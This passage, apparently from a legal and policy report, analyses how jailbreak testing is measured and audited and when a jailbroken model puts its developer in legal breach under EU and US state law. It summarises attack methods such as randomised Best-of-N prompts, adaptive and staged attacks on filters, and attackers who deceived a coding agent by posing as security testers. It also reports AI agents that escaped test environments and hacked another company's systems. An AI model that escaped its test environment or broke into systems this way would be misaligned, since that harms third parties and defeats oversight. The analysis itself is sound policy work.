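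The formula also shows how large a test must be. If a service refuses all 300 test questions, its true failure rate could still be around 1%, because a service that fails 1% of the time would refuse all 300 in about one test out of 20. To rule out a failure rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, a tester needs about 3,000 questions, all refused, and to rule out 0.01%, about 30,000.

### Where independence fails

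Real attempts are seldom independent, and the errors can go in either direction.

If a model always refuses 999 of 1,000 questions and always answers the remaining one, its average failure rate is 0.1%. An attacker who keeps repeating one question will succeed at once if it is the one the model answers, and will never succeed otherwise. The 63% in the table describes neither case. When success rates differ between requests and an attacker keeps repeating one request picked at random, the formula with the average rate overstates the chance of success.

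In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made random changes to harmful requests, such as shuffling letters and adding odd capitals, and submitted up to 10,000 versions of each. They got harmful answers to 89% of the requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024. The success rate rose with the number of attempts, but more gradually than it would if every request had the same chance p of succeeding on each attempt, because some requests succeeded after relatively few versions while others took thousands.

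The formula errs in the other direction when attackers learn. A person who gets a partial answer on the fortieth attempt will build on it, so p rises with further attempts. Attackers also share what they find. Once somebody posts a reliable jailbreak, the next person needs only one attempt, and the developer's earlier average for p is out of date. p changes again when the developer blocks the jailbreak.

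For the same reason, a fixed set of questions gives little information about attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks that adapted to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were close to zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original figures may have been accurate, but they described how the defences performed against attacks that took no account of them.

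### How much depends on the tester

Red-teaming is meant to solve this problem because red-teamers adapt their attacks, but the result depends on the red team as well as the model.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed public examples of red-teaming and the research literature in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, an early account of how uneven the practice was. Exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in what the team attacked, who took part, what resources they had and what the developer did with the findings. Two companies could therefore both truthfully report that they had red-teamed a model after doing quite different things. Feffer and colleagues also warned that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater".

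Later work shows how much test results can vary with the attack method and the attacker's access to the model. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a model with filters on both requests and answers, and attacked it with a set of requests about catastrophic misuse. A conventional attack never succeeded. They then attacked the layers one after another and combined what worked, which raised the success rate to 71%. When they developed the staged attack on a substitute, without access to the target, it still succeeded 33% of the time. The same safeguards would therefore look perfect or poor depending on which of these figures a developer reported.

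Time and the number of testers matter too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of Anthropic's filters without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic then opened a revised version to the public for about a week, with eight questions. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The comparison is imperfect, because the revised version refused fewer harmless requests and may have been easier to break. Even so, a developer that had stopped after the first exercise could have reported 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, and readers might have taken that as near proof of robustness.

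In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 214,000 attempts by 1,674 people on a set of hacking challenges. Automated approaches succeeded in 69.5% of cases and manual ones in 47.6%, yet only about 5% of participants used automation. Those few may simply have been better hackers, so the gap may reflect skill as well as tools. Either way, the concern for a regulator is much the same, because a team without automation may miss weaknesses that another team would find.

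Testers measure attack success in different ways. One reports the share of all attempts that succeeded, and another the share of questions for which at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. In a large public competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), participants made 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules, and over 60,000 succeeded, or little more than 3%. But most agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Both results are accurate, but a company promoting its agent would choose to report the first. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates are unsound for reasons like this.

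A red-teaming result is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also describes the team, its access to the model, the time it had, its methods and what it counted as a success. The European code calls for much of this information. Results under the Chinese pass marks depend less on the testers' skill, but mainly because the tests leave out attackers who adapt.

### What a flawed measure can still show

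Testing is still useful to a regulator, because a successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. If a red team finds nothing, the model may be robust or the team may lack skill. But if an amateur gets weapons advice from a model in ten minutes, using a jailbreak that has been on public forums for a year, the amateur's skill hardly matters. The developer either did not try the attack or tried it and released the model anyway.

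A crude test can expose a developer that has left out available protections. FAR.AI's low-budget attacks on four leading models showed that two lacked protection available at the time, though they did not prove that the two that withstood them were safe. Regulators can use a pass mark in the same way if they treat it as a minimum. A chatbot that answers a fifth of the plainly forbidden questions has a problem, though one that answers none may still be unsafe.

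Blocking only the well-known jailbreaks would still stop people who just copy what they find on forums. A test would therefore be useful even if, as critics can reply, firms do only the minimum needed to pass. A developer might collect those jailbreaks the week before the test, block exactly those and change nothing else, and companies do often treat minimum standards this way. But a duty to test is most needed for developers that have not managed to block even the well-known jailbreaks.

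A floor is less useful for telling a careful developer from a very careful one, which is what matters for a model like Tern. Measuring how much effort it takes to break a model works better for this, and a gap as wide as the fortyfold one AISI found between two models is unlikely to come from variation in the testers' performance. Such measurements are slow and need scarce experts, so a regulator could reasonably reserve them for models where a single successful attack might be catastrophic and use a cheap fixed test for the rest. The regulator would have to keep replacing the fixed test's questions, since developers will train their models on any set that stays in use for long.

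## Who checks the developer's own testing?

Usually nobody outside the company checks the developer's testing. The developer generally chooses the attacks, runs them and judges the results, and an authority sees what the developer writes down afterwards. If Tern's developer reports that five testers spent 800 hours on its weapons filter without finding a reliable jailbreak, the authority can't tell from the report alone whether the testers were skilled.

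Some arrangements involve outsiders. The last column of the table shows who would normally pay, since a company that has to arrange a check usually bears the cost.

| Arrangement | What the outsider examines | Question | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| European code, before release | The model, if necessary with few safeguards | How dangerous is the model, and do its safeguards hold? | The developer |
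| European code, after release | The model on sale and the version with the fewest safeguards | Is the risk still acceptable? | Access is free, but evaluators must fund their own work |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Mainly the developer's records | Did the developer follow its own framework? | The developer |
| White House accord | Not specified | Do the company's controls work as intended? | The developer |

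### Outside evaluators before release

Appendix 3.5 of the code of practice requires signatories to have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model. The evaluators must know the risk in question, have experience in testing models and be able to keep sensitive information secure. The developer must give them adequate access, time and resources, and it may not store or analyse their test runs without their permission. Without this restriction, the developer could see the attacks and block those exact wordings before the evaluators had finished.

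The code allows two exceptions. One is that a company doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which leaves scarce experts free for the models that need them. Suppose Tern's developer brings out Tern Mini, a smaller and cheaper version. Tern Mini qualifies if it scores no higher than Tern on relevant tests of ability, creates no materially different way to cause harm, and has no known difference, such as a weaker filter, that could materially raise the risk.

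But outside evaluators may never have tested the reference model itself. According to Samwald and colleagues, a company can use a model that was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 as a reference model, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later loses that status, the company has six months to find another or put the newer model through the full assessment.

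The other exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. The code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, so Tern's developer might require its filter to withstand 700 hours of attack instead of 600. A company that wanted to avoid outside evaluators could offer a low fee and wait for the call to fail, but it would have to justify its use of the exception to the AI Office, which could ask why nobody applied.

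When evaluators do take part, the company must give the AI Office any available report they write, but the evaluators keep control over its publication. The company must also explain why it chose them and describe the access they had, unless the evaluators give the AI Office this information directly. The company may release Tern against their advice if it can justify doing so, but it must state whether and how their findings affected its decision.

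### Free access after release

Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 of the code also requires the signatory to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators also get the model's chains of thought, the intermediate text that many models produce before they answer. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too.

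Access to the less protected version matters because a university team with an ordinary account would mostly see refusals. But a version of Tern that answers questions about weapons is dangerous to hand out, so the company may set stricter security rules and give fewer people access. It must still publish its criteria for judging applications.

The code doesn't define an adequate number of testers. Free access also doesn't cover their salaries, so a group without a grant or a public budget may have permission to test Tern but no staff to do it.

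### Illinois's audit

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. The auditors will have a narrower task than evaluators under the code. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), they check whether a company follows its own published framework, not what the model can do or whether its safeguards are adequate.

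Such an audit would catch the developer of Tern 2, which promised 400 hours of expert attacks and paid for 300, but it would find nothing wrong with the rival that promised only to use suitable methods. The Center also sees this problem in existing frameworks, which contain phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input" that no auditor can meaningfully check.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, but NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and other technology trade groups opposed the audit as premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The Center replies that everyone has until 2028 to prepare and that the law will itself encourage people to develop the missing expertise, though this is more a hope than an argument. Its stronger reply is that the audit is modest enough not to need an agreed measure of safety. For example,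 an auditor can establish from invoices and test logs whether 400 hours of attacks took place, even if experts disagree about whether 400 hours is enough.

Audit requirements are useful because a state can't punish a developer for breaking its testing promises unless it finds out, and a developer is unlikely to volunteer that it skipped tests. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations over the final law.

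### A register of auditors

California has started by regulating the auditors instead. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reported on 10 September that Governor Newsom had signed two bills on outside audits and assessments of AI. AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an early version, under which auditors would enrol with a state agency and meet minimum standards whenever they audited AI under a state statute.

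AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarises a March 2026 version of the bill that also prohibited conflicts of interest and had the agency handle reports of misconduct. The auditor's report would go to the audited company, according to a summary by the legislative tracker LegiPlex.

A register of this kind governs how auditors behave but doesn't require developers to hire one. California's SB 53 doesn't require an audit either, so Tern 2's developer could comply with it without hiring an enrolled auditor. The register would matter more if California later adopted an audit requirement like Illinois's.

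### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary safety accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive all the resulting reports.

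Under the accord, an outside party has to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a filter designed to stop only casual misuse could pass the assessment and still fail against a skilled attacker. The accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards.

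A company that quietly dropped its outside auditor would break its commitment under the accord, but the accord alone would not make this illegal. It would be illegal if the company had also written the commitment into the safety framework that California requires it to follow. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### The uninvited tester

Many useful discoveries come from people no company appointed, and the law can make their work risky. Suppose a doctoral student wants to test whether Tern's filter works in Hungarian. She has an ordinary paid account, and the terms of service forbid trying to get around the safeguards. The company could close her account mid-study or sue her for breach of contract.

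Anti-hacking law may also apply. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is allowed to use part of a system doesn't exceed authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. This helps the student, who only types into a chatbot that she pays for. But the court did not decide whether limits in a contract can count as limits on access.

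In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, which the act allows in some cases. It also may not cover AI testing that isn't looking for security flaws, such as checking whether Tern insults certain nationalities. In Britain, where the main hacking statute dates from 1990, the cybersecurity company NCC Group listed modernising cybercrime law among the important questions still open in 2026.

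In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other AI researchers proposed a "safe harbour", in which companies would promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. Under Measure 3.5 of the European code, signatories make a similar promise not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. The promise covers only evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as that they don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten anyone.

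Evaluators must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which gives the company time to repair a weakness before others can exploit it. The company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings. Without a limit, it could keep an embarrassing result secret by repeatedly claiming that the repair was nearly ready. A longer delay is allowed if it is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. A universal jailbreak of Tern's weapons filter would likely qualify.

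The promise binds only companies that have signed the safety chapter, and it cannot bind a prosecutor. It protects "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means people the company has admitted under Measure 3.5. The student never applied, so it is far from clear that the promise covers her.

A statutory defence could protect outside researchers who test a model for weaknesses, but it would be hard to draft. A criminal who gets caught attacking the model can also claim to be a researcher, and the company's logs may look the same in both cases. Requiring approval in advance would solve this problem, but it would let the company choose its critics unless an independent body, such as a university, vetted the researchers.

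### When the test itself is a crime

Testing whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material involves asking it for some, so a tester makes an illegal image if the safeguards fail. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that the law blocked companies from testing for such material, or exposed them to significant legal risk, so developers couldn't identify when their safeguards failed. The same applied to extreme pornography and to intimate images made without consent. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a warning in the House of Lords that public safety organisations faced this legal risk as well as developers.

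A developer can lawfully test some of its protections, for example by disconnecting the image generator and checking whether the filter recognises a forbidden request. But that won't show what the generator would produce from a request the filter misses. This problem becomes more pressing as legislators add duties. For example, a provider that must take reasonable safety measures under the EU's new ban on such generators needs a way to find out whether those measures work.

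Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows a minister to create defences for people authorised to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025* factsheets. The minister may attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw it. Breaking the conditions could become an offence, punishable by a fine.

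The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but a tester has no defence until both Houses of Parliament approve regulations setting it out and the minister then authorises the tester. Anyone who tests without authorisation commits the same offences as before. The defence covers only listed offences involving obscene, abusive or intimate material, so it wouldn't help a tester accused of hacking. The Act permits this testing but doesn't require developers to do it or to apply for authorisation.

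### Will a paid checker be lenient?

All the arrangements above give the developer a large say in who examines it. A developer that hires its own checker can hire a different one next year, so the checker may decide every doubtful point in the developer's favor.

One reply is that evaluators have reputations to lose. An evaluator who praised Tern's filter a month before a teenager broke it would struggle to find other work. This works only if outsiders can read the evaluation. A confidential report to a board committee puts the evaluator's reputation at much less risk, so the code's rule that evaluators control publication is more important than it looks.

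Another approach is to leave the checker little room for leniency. An Illinois auditor who has to establish whether 400 hours of testing took place can't easily pass a developer that did only 300. But a check this simple doesn't assess whether the testing was any good. Rules against conflicts of interest, like those in the California bill, can stop an auditor from also selling the company advice, but they don't remove the conflict that people worry about most, which is the audit fee.

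The most direct remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. Esther Duflo and other economists tested this in an experiment, published in 2013, with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

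The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that payment alone was to blame. Emissions are also easier to remeasure than robustness. If a second red team breaks a filter that the first couldn't, the first may have been lenient or just less skilled. Still, a regulator could assign evaluators to AI developers and charge the developers for them.

Governments can also do the testing themselves. The British AISI isn't funded by fees from the companies it examines, though it does depend on their cooperation. In the United States, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 on government review of powerful models before release. The final order allows 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). If those are calendar days, they include about 21 working days, so reviewers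 would have to start almost immediately to get the 20 working days that the European code describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

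## Is a developer in breach when its model is jailbroken?

A successful jailbreak rarely puts the developer in breach by itself. The laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois require an adequate effort, or the effort that the developer promised, rather than safeguards that never fail. However, a jailbreak can be evidence that the effort fell short.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and Article 9 lets some risk remain. A developer can do all the testing and mitigation that Article 55 requires and still miss something. The code of practice requires a safety margin in case people get around the safeguards, so it can hardly treat every jailbreak as a violation. The state laws hold a developer to its own published framework, and no sensible framework would promise that a model will never be jailbroken.

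Fault also matters in the EU. Under Article 101 (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 101* page), the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model only for what it did "intentionally or negligently". Suppose five testers attack Tern, the invented model with the weapons filter, for 800 hours without success. A week after release, a stranger gets past the filter with a trick nobody had thought of. The developer would have a strong defence, because it neither intended the failure nor was obviously careless.

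The Commission could answer that Article 55 also requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, which looks more like a duty to achieve a result. It could add that a recital lists circumvention of safety measures among the threats. If a teenager got past Tern's filter in ten minutes with a trick from a public forum, 800 hours of logged testing would be a weak excuse. How easy the jailbreak was therefore matters more than the fact that it worked.

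### What would make it a breach

Suppose someone posts a jailbreak that gets weapons advice out of Tern 2, the successor model that is large enough to be covered by the state laws as well. Whether the developer has broken the law depends mostly on what the developer did before and after the jailbreak.

| What the developer did | Article 55 and the code | The three state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Never attacked its own model | Breach | Breach only if its framework promised such tests |
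| Left a known weakness open | Breach if the remaining risk was unacceptable | Breach only if its framework promised to act |
| Broke a published promise about testing | Strong evidence of a breach if the promise came from the code | Breach |
| Failed to report a serious incident | Breach | Breach, but few jailbreaks lead to an incident that the developer must report |
| Made a false statement about its safeguards | Breach if the statement answered a formal request from the Commission | Breach if it was materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk, unless reasonable and made in good faith |

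In the first row, the developer was in breach of Article 55 before anyone posted the jailbreak, which only revealed the missing tests. Under the state laws, by contrast, weak safeguards are not a violation in themselves. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the Illinois law, lists the main failures for which a large developer may have to pay penalties: missing documents, a misleading statement, a missing audit, an unreported incident and a failure to follow its own framework.

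A developer that breaks its promise breaches the state laws even if keeping the promise would not have prevented the jailbreak. Tern 2's developer promised 400 hours of attacks but paid for only 300. It cannot defend itself by proving that the jailbreak would still have worked after the full 400.

The hardest case is a jailbreak that exploits a weakness the developer already knew about. Every developer knows of some weaknesses in its models, and the code allows it to leave them unfixed as long as the overall risk is acceptable. The code sets no deadline for fixing them, but the developer must review its safety framework if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the framework is no longer adequate (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

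Suppose a customer reports the jailbreak on 1 March. The company switches off detailed chemistry answers the next day and has a better filter running by 10 March. That response would be hard to call negligent. If the same jailbreak still works in June, the company has known for three months that its filter doesn't stop it, and the Commission would have a much better case.

A jailbreak comes closest to being a breach in itself under the EU's new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. Part of the test for a breach is whether the system produces such material foreseeably and reproducibly. A jailbreak that works every time and that any user could find would be strong evidence of this, but a single lucky attempt would not.

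### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations worldwide. It believed the Chinese state sponsored the attackers. They had misled the model by presenting their work as legitimate security testing and hiding the purpose of individual tasks. The model did most of the work, while people chose the targets and approved important steps. A small number of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic said it had noticed the activity in mid-September, closed the accounts, and informed affected organisations and the authorities.

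This was a jailbreak, since the attackers were users who got the model to do what its safeguards should have prevented. No authority has announced a finding that Anthropic broke any of the laws discussed here. One can therefore only infer what each law would have required an authority to examine, and the public account leaves out many of the facts that would decide the outcome.

In September 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act applied only if the attackers used a model released on or after 2 August that year, and even then the European Commission could not yet enforce it.

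If the regulator had been able to investigate, it would probably have started with Anthropic's risk scenarios, because large-scale cyberattacks are one of the four risks that every signatory of the code must examine. It could have asked whether the scenarios included a group with a state's resources, and whether testers had tried posing as security professionals. That pretence is obvious to try because real security firms use such models to look for holes in their clients' networks. It is also hard to block, since an honest tester and a spy may type the same request, and a filter strict enough to stop the spy would turn away many of the people who defend networks. The code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently" robust, so a developer can argue that it struck a reasonable balance.

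The Commission would also have looked at what happened afterwards. A developer may rely partly on monitoring to catch what its filter misses. Anthropic's monitoring caught the campaign, but an authority would want to know how long that took. Under the code, the company has five days to send the AI Office a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach after it learns that its model was involved. A break-in at one of the targets could well count as such a breach. The public account two months later would not have met this reporting duty.

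If California's SB 53 had already been in force, the attorney general would have compared Anthropic's conduct with its published framework. Anthropic would have been in breach if the framework promised that testers would try to deceive the model in this way and nobody did. If the framework promised only to assess cyber risks by suitable methods, the attorney general would have had little basis for finding a breach.

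Anthropic would probably not have had to report the campaign under SB 53. Nothing in its account suggests deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer, but that doesn't apply here because it was the attackers who deceived the model. Anthropic probably told the public more voluntarily than the law would have required.

New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same definition of an incident, so its shorter deadline would have made no difference. But the act requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles its mitigations, which would have given the attorney general more promises to check. The version the legislature first passed would have let her ask whether the safeguards were appropriate, although it too was aimed at much greater harm than the campaign is known to have caused.

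Under Illinois's SB 315, an outside auditor would look for the same broken promises from 2028, whether or not an attack had occurred. According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor must describe any material deviation and the reasons for it, and the developer must send a redacted copy of the report to the attorney general. The state could then learn from the report that the developer had skipped a test.

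### Powers and penalties

The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrective steps and issue fines. In serious cases the Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU. The state attorneys general, by contrast, have to go to court.

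| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Can private persons sue under the statute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (Article 99), from December 2027 | National authorities, or the AI Office if the same company built the system and its underlying general-purpose model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover; €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information | No express right, but they can complain to an authority |
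| AI Act, banned systems (Article 99) | National authorities and the AI Office | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Yes, according to the Commission |
| AI Act, general-purpose models (Article 101) | The Commission, through the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover | No express right, but companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | No, for the safety duties |
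| New York, RAISE Act | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No, for the safety duties |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; up to $1,000 a day for failures over the disclosure statement | No, for the safety duties |

The maximum for each EU fine is normally the higher of the two amounts. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a compliance vendor's summary of the Article 99 fines, notes that the lower amount applies to small and medium-sized companies.

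The heaviest fines apply to the banned image generators. The Commission says individuals can enforce this ban directly in court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). This is presumably because national courts can directly apply a clear prohibition in an EU regulation. It is less obvious that a court would do the same with Article 55, which uses many vague words like "adequate". Someone harmed by a jailbreak may also have a claim under general law, but the penalties in the table do not compensate victims, and in Illinois they go to a state fund.

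European penalties can be much larger than American ones. Suppose Tern 2's developer has a yearly turnover of two billion euros or dollars. The maximum penalty under Article 101 is €60 million, while the maximum for a first violation in any of the three states is $1 million. The company takes in about 38 million a week, so postponing the launch by a week to finish its tests might well cost more than the American penalty for skipping them. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit brings bad publicity, but the penalty alone is unlikely to worry a company racing a competitor.

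### How the code affects a fine

Article 101 doesn't set fixed amounts below the maximum. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice, and the fine must be proportionate. Before deciding, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The Court of Justice of the EU can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

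The article does not specify whether the commitments count for or against a company. The natural reading is that they help a company that took them seriously. Suppose Tern's developer kept all its commitments except that it never tested the filter in Hungarian, and the Commission finds this negligent. The developer could cite everything else it did under the code as a reason for a low fine. A company that signed the code and then ignored it could hardly expect the same treatment, and the wording would let the Commission count the broken commitments against it.

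A company that never signed the code has no such commitments to cite. Not signing is not an offence, and the company could still argue that its own testing made the infringement less serious. But it would have to explain an unfamiliar programme to the Commission, while a signatory can go through the code measure by measure.

The Commission also needs detailed procedural rules before it can impose these fines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years. The code requires signatories to keep their safety records for at least ten years, so the evidence should still exist.

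### Enforcement so far

No fine under Article 101 or penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

The AI Office used its new powers within a month of getting them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Office's first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set concerned safety, including outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies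 as recipients, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

These requests do not mean that the Commission suspects a particular breach. But failing to answer one, or answering misleadingly, can itself lead to a fine under Article 101.

On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the companies had filed incident reports, but that Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to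 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Virkkunen described investigations as a possible later step, though some outlets had already called the earlier requests an investigation.

Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers these incidents, because the models were still in testing and Article 2(8) exempts testing and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official replied that the Act does apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official can cite Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development, but the companies could reasonably challenge that reading in court because the exemption is worded broadly. This doubt does not arise when someone jailbreaks a model that is already on the market.

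Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urge the Commission to follow its questions with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also object that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, apparently without relying on SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. The front page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it was testing, failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about how securely it tested. It also states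 that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests.

According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the lawsuit's allegations. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that several other attorneys general are investigating.

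Nobody jailbroke OpenAI's models in this case, so a judgment would not settle when a jailbreak amounts to a breach. But two of the allegations, that OpenAI made misleading statements and disregarded its own rules, resemble failures that SB 53 penalises. Bonta may have had practical reasons to prefer the older statutes. SB 53 binds a company to its published framework but not to its internal policies, and it caps the penalty at a million dollars per violation. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models and give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

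## Does compliance protect a developer from being sued?

A developer that has met all its safety duties can still lose a lawsuit. In the EU and the United States, compliance is normally only evidence in the developer's favour, and a court can decide that the developer should have done more. Breaching a safety duty affects a case more than compliance does, because the injured person may no longer have to prove the hardest part of their claim. Some statutes give compliant developers a defence, but these general rules apply everywhere else.

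Suppose a company sells a talking pill dispenser that uses a language model to answer a patient's questions and release her tablets. A safeguard is meant to stop the model from releasing a second dose within six hours. The patient's nephew, trying to show off, finds a wording that gets past the safeguard. The patient trusts the machine, takes the second dose, spends a week in hospital and then sues the company.

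### The EU's new product liability rules

In the EU, her claim would depend largely on *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the original date of 9 December, which had left products released that day covered by neither directive. Member states have to write the directive into their own law, so the patient would sue under, for example, Italian or Polish law.

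The directive expressly treats software as a product, even if the customer gets it for free. Under Recital 13, the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024). The main exemption is for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

Liability under the directive is strict, so the patient has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. If the company built the dispenser on another firm's language model, she can also sue that firm, provided the model was defective and made the dispenser defective. The model's developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the dispenser's design or from the instructions that the dispenser's maker gave the developer.

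The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. The job candidate who lost out to a rigged CV has suffered none of these, unless the experience made her ill. A business also has no claim if an attacker used a jailbroken model to steal its files, because only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive.

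### When is a jailbreakable product defective?

Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, such as how people could foreseeably use the product and whether it continues to learn after sale. Those circumstances also include "relevant product safety requirements, including safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements".

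Article 15 of the AI Act would be such a requirement for the dispenser if the dispenser is a high-risk medical device and the accident happens after the high-risk rules begin to apply to it in August 2028. The article requires resilience against manipulation, which is relevant to safety because a manipulated dispenser can poison somebody. It also protects the confidentiality of training data, but failing to protect that data would be irrelevant to an overdose.

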